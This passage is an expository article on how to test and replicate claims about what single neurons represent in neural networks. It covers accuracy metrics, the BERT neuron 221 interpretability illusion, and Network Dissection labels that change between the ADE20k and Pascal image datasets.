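# Reproducing and confirming claims about what single neurons represent

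## What a claim about a neuron says, and what repeating it can test

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer contains many units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The resulting value, σ(w·x + b), is the neuron's activation, where x is the list of incoming numbers, w the weights, b the constant and σ the function. Training sets the weights, and nobody decides beforehand what any one neuron should respond to.

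In a language model, a neuron has one activation for each token, which is a word or part of a word. In an image network, the unit is often a channel, which applies the same weights at every position in the image and so produces a grid of activations. Researchers usually reduce the grid to one number by taking its average or maximum.

For about a decade, researchers have looked for neurons whose activations match something a person would recognise, and they have reported many. Whether these reports are true can matter outside the laboratory. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, imagine a network that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays and has a neuron labelled as representing lung opacity. If the neuron actually responded to markings that one hospital puts on its films, a doctor who believed the label would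 trust the prediction for a bad reason.

Such a label usually comes from looking at the inputs that activate the neuron most. For example, a researcher might pick neuron 40 in a late layer of an image network. She runs 100 photographs, her probing dataset, through the network and records the neuron's activation on each. She then looks at the few photographs with the highest activations, called the top-activating examples. The top five all show dogs, so she writes down that neuron 40 detects dogs.

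The five photographs she has looked at may have other things in common, such as fur, grass or a collar, and she knows nothing yet about the other 95. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, give a real example from ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier. Judging from the images that most strongly activated its neuron 162, two labels looked reasonable, one about small round beards and one about curly, dense coats. When they checked both, the beards had an activation rate of only 0.26 and the curly coats one of 0.98.

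### Five claims in one sentence

"Neuron 40 detects dogs" can mean at least five things, each more ambitious than the one before:

1. Coverage: the neuron fires on dogs.
2. Exclusivity: it fires only on dogs.
3. Generality: it does both on any natural input, whatever collection the input comes from.
4. Causal role: changing its activation changes what the network does about dogs.
5. Localization: it alone carries the concept, and no other neuron or group of neurons would do as well.

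Activations are numbers, so whether a neuron "fires" depends on the threshold someone chooses. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, count any activation above zero. Yan and colleagues count only the highest 5% in their simulations. The same neuron's firing can look closely tied to dogs under one threshold and unrelated to them under another.

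If neuron 40 does not fire on a photograph of a dog, that is evidence against coverage, and if it fires on a photograph of a sofa, that is evidence against exclusivity. Read literally, each claim is false if there is a single counterexample. Almost no neuron would meet that standard, so researchers report rates and disagree about how high they need to be. Testing coverage requires dog photographs collected without regard to the neuron, and testing exclusivity requires inputs collected because they make it fire. Huang and colleagues therefore build two test sets for each neuron when they check whether it activates on "all and only" the inputs that fit its label.

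A claim of generality covers unlimited inputs, so no number of datasets can prove it, but one new dataset in which neuron 40 ignores dogs, or fires on something else, is enough to refute it. People can disagree about which inputs count as natural, so a critic who takes her counterexamples from cartoons has to argue that cartoons count. The claim can also hold in one dataset and fail elsewhere. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) distinguish a global concept, which becomes steadily more common as activation rises anywhere in the space of inputs, from a dataset-level concept, which does so only in the region that one dataset occupies. If "dog" is a dataset-level concept for neuron 40, the researcher saw a real pattern but described it too broadly.

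Recording a neuron's activations can't show whether it has a causal role, because a network may encode information that it never uses. Finding out requires changing the activations. While the network processes "The year after 2023 is", Huang and colleagues replace the neuron's activation with the one it had on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the output should become 2001. If the output is still 2024, the neuron has no such role in that task.

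For neuron 40, one could set the activation to zero on dog photographs, or raise it on cat photographs, and check whether the network's labels change. Both results need interpretation. Zeroing may change nothing because other neurons compensate, or it may also spoil the labels for cats and cars, in which case the effect has little to do with dogs. A causal claim is doubtful when interventions in both directions move the dog outputs no more than the same interventions on random neurons do. Huang and colleagues think that a single task on which the swap works is strong evidence for an explanation, while each failed task lowers confidence a little. That seems right, and it means that causal claims are easier to support than to refute.

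A claim that a function is localized in particular neurons is wrong if other neurons do the job equally well. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, trained simple classifiers to recognise parts of speech from small sets of neurons in BERT, a language model from Google. Thirty neurons picked by the best selection method gave an accuracy of 0.95, while thirty random neurons gave 0.81 and a hundred random ones gave 0.92. The 0.95 on its own is therefore poor evidence that those particular thirty neurons are special. The random neurons' accuracy doesn't prove that parts of speech are represented everywhere in BERT, though, because Fan and colleagues attribute part of it to the classifier, which can learn the task from almost any features.

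A neuron can pass a later test on the list and fail an earlier one. If neuron 40 fires on dogs and on cars, and zeroing it makes the network worse at both, it has a causal role for dogs but isn't exclusive to them. So evidence for one claim doesn't establish the others, and a researcher who doesn't say which one she means is hard to prove wrong.

### Three ways to repeat the work

A re-run repeats the analysis with the same network, data and measure. Because the analysis is all computation, the numbers should be almost identical. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) sets near bitwise agreement as the expectation in many cases. A re-run tests only whether the researcher got the arithmetic and the code right for whichever of the five claims she measured. It adds no further support for generality, because it uses no new inputs. Someone who re-runs the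 "dog" analysis will find the same five dogs at the top and learn that the researcher reported her list honestly.

A re-test keeps the neuron and the network the same but changes the data or the measure. It is the repetition that matters for a claim about a named neuron in a named network, and it can test all five claims. New dog photographs test coverage, new photographs of everything else test exclusivity, and a new collection tests generality. If the original researcher only recorded activations, an intervention tests the causal role. Running the same measurement on other neurons tests localization.

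Replication in a new network applies the method to a network that someone has retrained or built differently. The label "neuron 40" does not carry over to the new network, because the order of units within a layer is an accident of training. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) makes this point about attention heads, a larger component of language models. Trott offers five senses in which components of two networks could be "the same": they perform the same function, sit at a similar depth, appear at a similar moment in training, connect to other parts in a similar way, or occupy a similar region of the space of weights. These criteria can give different results. Trott followed heads that attend to the previous token in nine training runs of each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. The heads emerged at around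 1,000 training steps almost every time, but their position varied a good deal more.

Single neurons often have no close match in other copies of the same model. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five copies of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. For each neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in each other copy whose activations correlated most closely with its own over 100 million tokens. From that correlation they subtracted the best one available after randomly mixing the neurons of each layer. The average excess was above 0.5 for only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) in the medium-sized model and about 4% in the small model.

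They concede that there is no principled way to choose the threshold, and the choice changes the result. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the exercise on five small models and found 11.3% of neurons above 0.4, 5.7% above 0.5 and 2.4% above 0.6. At any of these thresholds, the large majority of neurons have no close counterpart, even under nearly ideal conditions.

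So if a retrained network has no dog neuron, the claim about neuron 40 in the old network is unaffected. Replication in a new network doesn't directly test any of the five claims, but it does test broader ones, such as that networks of this design tend to develop a dog neuron, or that the labelling method works on more than one network. People who publish neuron labels often want readers to believe a broader claim like these too, and in that case a retrained network is the right test.

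The standard vocabulary only partly fits these distinctions. The National Academies use "reproducibility" only when the data and code are the same, which is a re-run, and "replicability" when studies of the same question each obtain their own data, which is close to a re-test on a new dataset. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) adds "robust" for the same data under a different analysis, so a re-test with a new measure checks robustness. Neither scheme has a separate word for a retrained network. Usage has also been unstable. The computing society ACM swapped its own definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated", according to its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020).

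### Putting numbers on the match

Suppose ten of the researcher's 100 photographs contain a dog. Neuron 40 fires on eight of them, and on twelve photographs without a dog.

| | Dog | No dog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron fires | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Neuron silent | 2 | 78 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Recall is the share of dog photographs on which the neuron fires, 8 out of 10, or 0.8. Precision is the share of photographs on which it fires that contain a dog, 8 out of 20, or 0.4. Although the top five photographs all showed dogs, most of the photographs on which the neuron fires do not. Recall should not be relied on alone, because it doesn't measure whether the neuron fires only for dogs.

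Which score is called precision and which is called recall depends on whether a paper treats the label or the neuron's firing as the prediction. Huang and colleagues treat the label as the prediction and the firing as the truth, so their precision is the 0.8 here and their recall is the 0.4. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) do the same in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. Comparing scores across papers therefore requires checking the formulas first.

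Jaccard overlap combines both errors in one figure. It is the number of items two sets share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The dog photographs and the firing photographs share 8, and 22 photographs appear in at least one of the two sets, so the overlap is 8/22, or 0.36. The same formula can also be used to compare lists of neurons. If two methods each pick ten neurons for a concept and agree on five, the overlap is 5/15, or 0.33.

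AUROC needs no threshold. It is the probability that a neuron activates more on a randomly chosen dog photograph than on a randomly chosen photograph without a dog, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ten dog photographs and 90 others make 900 pairs. In 624 of them (8 × 78), the neuron fires on the dog photograph but not the other, so the dog photograph has the higher activation. In 24 (2 × 12), the reverse is true. In the remaining 252, the neuron fires on both photographs or neither, so the order depends on the exact activations. If the dog photograph has the higher activation in half of those, the AUROC is 750 out of 900, or 0.83.

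An AUROC of 0.83 sounds much better than a precision of 0.4, but both describe the same neuron. The gap widens when the concept is rarer. If we keep the ten dogs and add 900 photographs without dogs, and the neuron fires on those at the same rate as on the original photographs without dogs, recall stays at 0.8 and AUROC at 0.83, but precision drops from 0.4 to about 0.06. Two researchers could correctly report these two precisions for the same neuron.

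Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures for this weakness. They took labels that fitted a neuron, randomly deleted half of the positive ones or randomly added as many false ones, and checked whether the score fell, as it should. In the dog example, the deletion would leave only five of the ten dogs labeled as dogs, four of which make the neuron fire. Recall would stay at 0.8, AUROC would fall to 0.82, and Jaccard overlap would nearly halve to 0.19. In the researchers' experiments on real networks, the deletion lowered AUROC, in the form used here, for only about 53% of neurons. It lowered Jaccard overlap for about 94%, and the addition lowered it for almost all. Recall and precision each failed one of the two tests.

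All of these scores are estimates from a sample, and a small sample can produce a disagreement by itself. According to a bound given by Yan and colleagues, measured recall lies within √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) of the true value with probability 1 − δ, where n is the number of photographs that contain the concept. At 95% confidence, the margin is 0.43 for ten photographs and 0.04 for a thousand. These are worst-case guarantees, and typical errors are smaller. If a researcher tries 1,000 candidate labels with ten photographs each and keeps the best, the margin rises to 0.73, because that label may have scored highest by luck.

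Published re-tests of neuron claims address three questions. The first is whether the score matches the reported one, once the measure, the threshold and the sampling error are the same or accounted for. The second is whether the label holds on data that the original researcher didn't use. If it doesn't, the third is whether the label was wrong from the start, whether it was true of only one dataset, or whether the two researchers tested different claims.

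## BERT neuron 221 on four text collections

Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 164,246 questions from the website Quora through BERT and sorted them by the activation of neuron 221 in the last layer. Questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears were near the top. The neuron seemed to respond to song titles, or perhaps just to the wording of such questions.

Bolukbasi and colleagues then gave the same network, with the same weights, 58,645 sentences from a Wikipedia-based question-answering dataset. The top sentences for neuron 221 now opened with dates and recorded events, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940, and had nothing to do with what songs mean. Among 198,085 sentences from novels, the top ones described people taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket. They call this an interpretability illusion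 and report that many other neurons behave the same way.

The three lists don't refute the song label by themselves, because every corpus has a top ten, however weak the activations. A perfect dog detector run on photographs of furniture would still rank one of them first. The label is in doubt if the dated events activate neuron 221 about as strongly as the song questions do, but the paper doesn't give those values. It does report that, over all neurons and all pairs of corpora, the activation ranges of the two top tens overlapped in 38% of cases. In those cases, neither list can be dismissed as a set of weak responses. In the other 62%, every top sentence from one corpus activates the neuron more strongly than every top sentence from the other, so a defender of the label from the higher corpus can still dismiss the lower list as weak responses.

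### What the annotators saw

To find out how common the illusion is, Bolukbasi and colleagues added a fourth corpus, a random sample of Wikipedia, which brought the total to 624,712 sentences. BERT puts a special token, usually called CLS, in front of every input, and researchers often treat its final-layer state as a summary of the sentence. This state is a list of 768 numbers, and a "neuron" in this study is one of them.

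For randomly chosen neurons, the researchers collected the ten sentences from a corpus with the highest activations. They also made two kinds of comparison set. For the first, they gave each of the 768 activations a random weight, added up the results, and took the ten sentences with the highest totals. These weights define a random direction; a single neuron is the direction with one weight of 1 and the rest 0. If single neurons were BERT's units of meaning, they should look more meaningful than random directions. The second kind contained ten sentences drawn at random from a corpus, to show how often people see a pattern in randomly chosen sentences.

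Two annotators judged each set. They knew which corpus the set came from, but not whether the sentences were top-activating or random. A pattern could be any property the sentences shared, such as a topic, a phrase or similar length.

| | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Annotators split | Neither saw one | Sentences per pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) | 3 (12%) | 6.8 |
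| Random directions | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) | 0 | 6.9 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) | 14 (48%) | 5.1 |

The top-activating sets clearly differ from random sentences, so the patterns are real properties of those sentences. But random directions produced these patterns about as often as neurons did, although the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the paper gives no confidence intervals. A convincing pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is therefore little evidence that the neuron is a special unit in BERT.

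The results also varied by corpus. Both annotators saw a pattern in all eight neuron sets from the question-answering sentences, but in only three of the six from novels.

Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. This average is harder to interpret than the percentages because it is unclear how many neurons it covers. The neuron sets listed for the separate corpora add up to 25, which is hard to reconcile with 25 neurons that each appeared on all four. One annotator also recorded 40 patterns for 25 directions, so some of the 2.5 may be several descriptions of the same set of top sentences. We can't tell how much of the 2.5 comes from changing the corpus without knowing how many distinct patterns people find in two separate groups of top sentences from the same corpus.

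### Why one neuron gathers several patterns

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose that BERT's sentence summaries occupy a separate region of space for each corpus. If so, the sentences furthest along a given direction come from a different region in each corpus and need not be alike. To test this, they trained a linear classifier to identify a sentence's corpus from its summary alone. It separated most of the corpora easily, and a two-dimensional map of the summaries showed four distinct clusters. This explains why the patterns change between corpora, but not why the patterns exist.

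Their explanation for the patterns is that BERT gives similar sentences similar summaries, so the ten sentences at the far end of any direction may just be neighbours. To test this, they measured each top sentence's similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the full space and to the other top sentences. Their locality score is the overlap between these two distributions, calculated in the same way as Jaccard overlap, and it should be high if a pattern comes from a local cluster. The score averaged 0.026 for the sets of top sentences that annotators found meaningful and 0.010 for the others (p = 0.0004). Within single corpora, the difference was significant at the 5% level for Quora and the novels, but not for the question-answering sentences (p = 0.09) or the Wikipedia sample (p = 0.06).

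These results support the idea that local clusters contribute to the patterns. Bolukbasi and colleagues conclude that the patterns arise primarily from local geometry, which seems too strong a claim to base on a difference between two averages. They concede that a high score alone can't distinguish a local cluster from a concept with a stable direction, but add that a stable direction can't be the source of the similarity when a neuron's apparent meaning changes between corpora.

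A few unusual sentences also recur in the top tens. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons, and the 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places. Several neurons had top sentences with nested quotation marks. The song questions that gave neuron 221 its label also contain them, so the label may describe Quora's outliers better than it describes the neuron. Outliers don't fully explain the illusion, though, because it persisted after Bolukbasi and colleagues left out the most distant 1% and 10% of sentences.

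They also blame the annotators, who may see patterns that aren't there. They did not test this separately, but the annotators differed a lot. Two of the six found fewer than 0.6 patterns per direction, and another found 1.6. Such mistakes probably account for only a small part of the 80%, since pairs of annotators agreed on a pattern in just 14% of the random sets.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) briefly gives a different cause, subtle polysemanticity, meaning that the neuron responds to several unrelated things. On this view, neuron 221 does respond to song questions, dated events and people emptying their pockets, and each corpus brings out one of these. All three labels would then be true but incomplete, whereas on the account of Bolukbasi and colleagues none of them needs to describe the neuron at all. One could test this by checking whether song questions from outside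 Quora strongly activate neuron 221, but the 2021 study reports no such check. The result for random directions doesn't settle which explanation is right, because a random mixture of coordinates also mixes whatever concepts those coordinates represent.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues think that some directions in BERT have a stable meaning despite the illusion. They describe global concepts, whose direction works everywhere, dataset-level concepts, whose direction works only in the region occupied by one corpus, and local concepts, which have no direction. If mathematics is a local concept, sentences about it form clusters, so "e=mc²" is near other sentences with numbers and symbols, but no direction leads to steadily more of them.

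An annotator can't use a direction's top ten sentences to tell the three kinds apart, because any of the three can produce ten similar sentences. The annotator can also miss global concepts altogether. If a direction mixes ten of them, its top ten might contain one sentence for each, and the annotator would see no pattern.

So they also ran a test that uses every sentence, with words as a proxy for concepts. They took one neuron and one token, sorted the sentences of a corpus by the neuron's activation, split the list into five equal groups (quintiles) and counted the token in each. The pair is monotonic if the count rises at every step or falls at every step. In the Quora questions, for example, "quick" becomes steadily rarer as the activation of neuron 275 increases. Five different counts can be ordered in 5! = 120 ways, two of which are monotonic, so the chance rate is 2/120, or 1.7%.

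They did this for all 768 neurons and the 915 tokens that appear at least 100 times in every corpus. Between 22.7% and 29.6% of the neuron-token pairs were monotonic within a single corpus. The share fell to between 7.4% and 10.9% for two corpora at once, between 3.0% and 4.2% for three, and 1.9% for all four.

The 1.9% of pairs that are monotonic in all four corpora is well above chance, since the 1.7% chance rate applies to a single corpus. If the order of the counts were random and independent in each corpus, a pair would be monotonic in all four about once in 13 million times (1/60⁴), and there were only about 700,000 pairs. A stricter baseline is the product of the rates observed in each of the four corpora, which is 0.5%, and the observed 1.9% is nearly four times that.

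For a concept to be global, the word's frequency must also change with activation in the same direction in every corpus. It rises in all four corpora for 0.8% of pairs and falls in all four for another 0.8%. The remaining 0.3 percentage points appear to be pairs in which the word gets more common with activation in one corpus and less common in another. The combined 1.6% is far above the 0.06% we would expect if the corpora were independent. We calculated that figure by multiplying the single-corpus rates for rising pairs, doing the same for falling pairs, and adding the two products. Some of the excess could come from a few tokens and neurons that form monotonic pairs unusually often, but there is good evidence that some links between neurons and words hold in all four corpora.

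However, only about 7% as many pairs are monotonic in all four corpora as in a typical single one. These pairs also don't look much like links to song titles or historical events. The tokens most often monotonic in all four were a quotation mark (for 125 neurons), "can" (120) and "is" (99). Of the top twenty, only "god" names a topic. A neuron that responded to a sentence's length or to whether it is a question could produce many of these links.

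### How much comes from looking only at the top

Oikarinen and colleagues agree that the choice of corpus matters, but they think the illusion also arose because Bolukbasi and colleagues looked only at highly activating sentences. Ten sentences are about 0.02% of even the smallest corpus. Reading them can show that the neuron activates most strongly on song questions, but not how many other song questions fail to activate it. The score that corresponds to viewing top examples also never fell when Oikarinen and colleagues added false labels, so a label that is much too broad can score as well as the right one.

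For neuron 221, this means that someone could have checked the song label using only the Quora data, by collecting all the questions about songs and counting how many activate the neuron. If most don't, the label was already wrong for Quora, and the switch to Wikipedia only revealed the error. Two of the same researchers had already criticised top-activation labels in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), where they cite evidence that such labels are easy to manipulate and hope that explanations of the whole activation range will be harder to manipulate.

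The reply is a short argument in an appendix, without new measurements on BERT, and the quintile test limits how much it can explain. That test covers the whole activation range, yet most links between neurons and words found in one corpus did not hold in all four. A label could be right about every question on Quora and still be wrong about novels. Looking beyond the top ten would remove labels that were never right for their own corpus, but not dataset-level concepts.

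Resampling the same corpus doesn't solve this either. Yan and colleagues measure a label's stability with a bootstrap, drawing many new samples from the probing dataset and labelling the neuron again on each. This shows how much the label depends on which inputs were in the sample. But if the dataset contains only Quora questions, the bootstrap can't show whether the label would change on sentences from novels.

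Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) argue in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* that "next-token neurons" may avoid the illusion. These neurons sit in a network's feed-forward layers and push it towards predicting one particular token. Each neuron's output weights determine how it changes the network's state when it is active. To find next-token neurons, they computed the dot product of these weights with the vector for every token in the vocabulary, and scored each neuron by its largest product. In GPT-2 Large, they kept the 40 highest-scoring neurons in each of the last five layers. One promotes "as", another "only" and another "number".

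They think such neurons are safer because the neurons are likely to predict the same token whatever the context, and because the text came from the Pile, a collection that includes code, books and academic writing. The researchers ran 10,000 prompts from the Pile and used the twenty that activated each neuron most. Each of the 50 sets of top prompts they report on contained text from at least two of the Pile's component datasets, most often four.

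The argument from prediction is better because a neuron's output weights are the same on every corpus, so no change of corpus can overturn the finding that they match "as". But this finding is about the neuron's effect on the output, while the song label was about its inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues treat these as separate problems that may need different explanations for the same neuron. The strongest prompts for the "as" neuron include both "as early as" and "such as", and different attention heads help to activate it in the two cases, so knowing which token it promotes doesn't fully explain when it becomes active.

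Mixing the sources gives weaker protection against the illusion, because a pooled list can hide conflicting labels if one source supplies most of the strongest activations. Bolukbasi and colleagues found such conflicts by looking at each corpus separately. Neo and colleagues acknowledge that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum only in particular contexts, and that they studied only the strongest activations. A direct test would take the top twenty prompts from each source separately and check whether the same token comes next. The neurons Neo and colleagues studied are also a selected group, so even if they all passed, the 25 that Bolukbasi and colleagues picked at random would be no easier to label.

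Some independent evidence suggests that random directions are less likely to look meaningful when judged by their effects on a model's output. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) examines directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to re-express a model's internal state as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. When the researchers intervened on the model, features from later layers had more explainable effects on its output, but random features had uninterpretable effects even in later layers. Output effects can therefore clearly distinguish learned features from random directions, but this result doesn't show that they would also distinguish ordinary neurons from random directions.

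### Other units and newer models

The neurons in the BERT study are coordinates of the state that BERT's last layer produces for the CLS token. They differ from feed-forward neurons, which each pass a weighted sum through a fixed nonlinear function. Because BERT applies that function to each feed-forward neuron separately, the neuron has a role that a mixture of neurons doesn't have. BERT doesn't do this to the coordinates of the final state, so it is less surprising that random directions looked as meaningful as coordinates, and the same result can't be assumed for feed-forward neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked informally at layers 2 and 7 and believe the illusion occurs there too, but they didn't analyse those layers fully.

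*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022) makes another well-known claim about BERT. It reports neurons in the feed-forward layers whose activation is positively correlated with the expression of a particular fact, such as the capital of Azerbaijan. Raising or lowering their activations makes the correct answer more or less likely. Bolukbasi and colleagues found shifting patterns in the same network, but both results could be right because the two papers study different units and selected them differently. An attribution method picked out the knowledge neurons for a given fact, while Bolukbasi and colleagues chose theirs at random.

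*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) has the closest later match to the random-direction comparison. It found that the coordinates of the residual stream, the running state that each layer of a language model reads and adds to, were no more interpretable than random directions. This agrees with the BERT result for a similar kind of unit, but the evidence came from interpretability scores rather than from blinded annotators.

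*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet first published in 2024, gives some support to the polysemantic account of feed-forward neurons. It reports that 50 random neurons, inspected by hand, typically activated in several unrelated contexts. If neurons in other models are like this, a label based on a corpus that contains only one of a neuron's contexts will be too narrow.

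Two more recent studies measure how far results for feed-forward neurons depend on the text. *RACE* (2026) ranks neurons by a score on three kinds of text (reasoning, code and general language) and compares the top 1% from each. The Jaccard overlap across all three was only 0.085 for feed-forward neurons, against 0.264 for attention neurons. Three random selections of that size would share almost no neurons, so some neurons do rank highly on all three kinds of text, but most of the selected ones do not. A neuron could, however, drop out of the top 1% without changing its meaning.

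Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, found a similar dependence within a single programming language. He measured how strongly the feed-forward neurons of OpenCoder-1.5B, a model trained on code, respond to elements of Python such as the "for" loop. He generated his prompts from a written list of factors, including length, nesting and nearby code, each at the rate found in a large collection of Python files. To measure noise, he drew the prompts twice, with different surroundings for the same core examples, and took the distance between the two resulting profiles. Each profile holds one number per neuron. When he re-weighted the factors to represent a different mix of code, the profile moved by a median of 2.34 times that distance. This result describes the profile over all neurons, so it doesn't show how often a single neuron would need a new label.

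## Image-network labels that change with the probing dataset

In image networks, a program can label a neuron by comparing its activations with each concept on a list, using photographs in which people have already marked the pixels that belong to each concept. Annotators, who may have contributed to the illusion around BERT neuron 221, don't have to look for a pattern in the neuron's top-activating examples. However, the label still depends on the photographs and the list.

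Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced a widely used method of this kind. Their probing dataset, Broden, merges five collections of labelled images and covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. The method labels a neuron (here a channel) in four steps:

1. Run every image through the network and record the neuron's activation at each position.
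2. Find the threshold that only the highest 0.5% of these activations exceed, counting all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. For each concept, calculate the Jaccard overlap between the marked pixels and the concept's pixels, known here as the intersection over union (IoU). The concept with the highest IoU becomes the label if its IoU is above 0.04.

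Suppose the dataset has ten photographs of 100 × 100 pixels, or 100,000 pixels. The method marks the 500 pixels with the highest activations. Buses cover 1,500 pixels, and 300 of the marked pixels are on a bus. The union is 500 + 1,500 − 300 = 1,700 pixels, so the IoU for "bus" is 300/1,700, or 0.18. Roads cover 10,000 pixels, and the other 200 marked pixels are on a road, so the IoU for "road" is 200/10,300, or 0.02, and the method labels the neuron "bus".

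The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. Here, a neuron would count as a bus detector with 77 of its marked pixels on a bus and the other 85% elsewhere. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors but not how networks rank. This result is more reassuring for comparing networks than for deciding what one neuron represents.

A concept's score also depends on how much of the dataset it covers. Because the method always marks about 0.5% of the pixels, a concept that covers fewer than 20 of every 100,000 pixels, or more than 12,500, can't pass however well the neuron matches it. The activation threshold is relative to the neuron's responses on the dataset, so even a neuron that responds weakly to everything has marked pixels.

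Despite these weaknesses, the method did well in a control comparison like the one in which BERT's neurons looked no better than random directions. Bau and colleagues took the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and replaced them with 256 random mixtures of those channels that preserve all the layer's information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Individual channels match human concepts much better than random directions do, although any one channel could still have the wrong label.

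### The same neurons labelled twice

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much such labels depend on the photographs. They ran Network Dissection twice on the penultimate layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images), both parts of Broden. The network, neurons and measure stayed the same, so this was a re-test with new data.

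A total of 123 neurons passed the 0.04 cut-off on both datasets. Ramaswamy and colleagues say in the main text that 60 of these received very different labels, but they list 69 (56%) in the appendix. The count depends partly on judgement, since they treat "runway" and "airplane" as similar but "sea" and "boat" as different. Both figures leave out neurons that passed on only one dataset.

They conclude that these explanations apply only to images like those in the probing dataset. Their appendix makes it possible to check this neuron by neuron, because it gives the IoU of both labels on both datasets for all 69 neurons. Here are five of them:

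| Neuron | ADE20k label | Its IoU on ADE20k | Its IoU on Pascal | Pascal label | Its IoU on Pascal | Its IoU on ADE20k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260 | flower | 0.082 | 0.064 | food | 0.069 | 0.033 |
| 185 | chair | 0.077 | 0.011 | horse | 0.153 | 0.014 |
| 183 | person | 0.041 | 0.003 | horse | 0.187 | 0.016 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | 0.005 | bus | 0.279 | 0.0 |
| 104 | cradle | 0.081 | 0.0 | bus | 0.112 | 0.0 |

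Neuron 260's label changed from "flower" to "food" on Pascal, but "flower" also passed the cut-off there and scored only 0.005 lower. The re-test therefore still supports the claim that this neuron responds to flowers. Its label changed only because the method keeps just the highest-scoring one.

The label "chair" failed for neuron 185 even though chairs appear in 13.5% of the Pascal-Context images, which gave the neuron many chances to match them. "Person" did even worse for neuron 183. Dataset Ninja's *PASCAL Context Dataset* reports that people appear in 3,919 of the images and cover about a fifth of each of those, which is roughly 8% of all pixels. Marking 0.5% of the pixels at random would give an IoU of about 0.005, but neuron 183 reached only 0.003.

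### Labels that had no real test

A low score counts against a label only if the dataset could have confirmed that label, and the zeros for "bus" don't meet that condition. "Bus" is the Pascal label of nine of the 69 neurons, and its IoU on ADE20k is 0.0 for all nine. ADE20k labels buses "autobus", which is the ADE20k label of two other neurons in the study. The zeros most likely come from a search of ADE20k for the name "bus" that found nothing. Otherwise, neuron 257, whose IoU of 0.279 for Pascal buses is the highest in the study's list, would have to overlap with practically no buses in ADE20k.

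"Airplane" and "train" follow the same pattern. ADE20k lists them as "plane" and "railroad train", and all nine of their scores are zero. In total, 18 of the 69 neurons seem to score zero because of a difference in names. Bau and colleagues merged synonyms when they built Broden, but the two lists in this study still use different words.

Neuron 257 would be a weak bus detector on ADE20k even with the right label. Its highest IoU for any ADE20k concept was 0.042, for "tent", so "autobus" can't have scored higher. Neuron 104's highest IoU was 0.081, so "autobus" could have scored almost twice the cut-off without becoming its label.

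Neuron 104's other label, "cradle", has a zero on Pascal, probably for another reason. In *The Role of Context for Object Detection and Semantic Segmentation*, Mottaghi, Chen and colleagues (2014) describe labelling every pixel of these images. The annotators started with 80 labels and could add their own, and Dataset Ninja counts 459 classes in the result. "Cradle" is not in *59 labels*, a list of the most frequent ones. If Pascal has a cradle label at all, cradles are probably rare there, so the zero is very weak evidence against the claim that neuron 104 responds to them.

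The same list gives a fairer count of failures. Of the 69 neurons, 20 have an ADE20k label among Pascal's 59 most frequent classes. Four of those labels also passed the cut-off on Pascal and 16 did not, although "mountain" (0.038) and "sofa" (0.033) each came close to it for one neuron. So at least 13% of the 123 ADE20k labels failed a reasonable test. The true share could be much higher, because most of the other changed labels never had such a test.

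Ramaswamy and colleagues consider whether polysemantic neurons explain the label changes, but reject this because only seven of the 69 neurons passed the cut-off for both concepts. That argument relies on the cross-scores, many of which are unusable. Even a correctly named concept may be too rare to pass. Dogs, for example, appear in 0.5% of the ADE20k images. If a dog fills 4% of each of those images, dogs cover 0.02% of the pixels, and even a perfect dog detector couldn't score above 0.04. Polysemanticity could therefore still explain many of the 69 changes.

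### Concept vectors and the choice of dataset

Ramaswamy and colleagues found a similar dependence for concept activation vectors, which represent a concept by a direction in the layer instead of by a single neuron. To get the vector for "chair", they trained a linear classifier on the layer's activations to separate images with chairs from images without, and used the classifier's weights as the vector. They did this for 32 concepts on each dataset.

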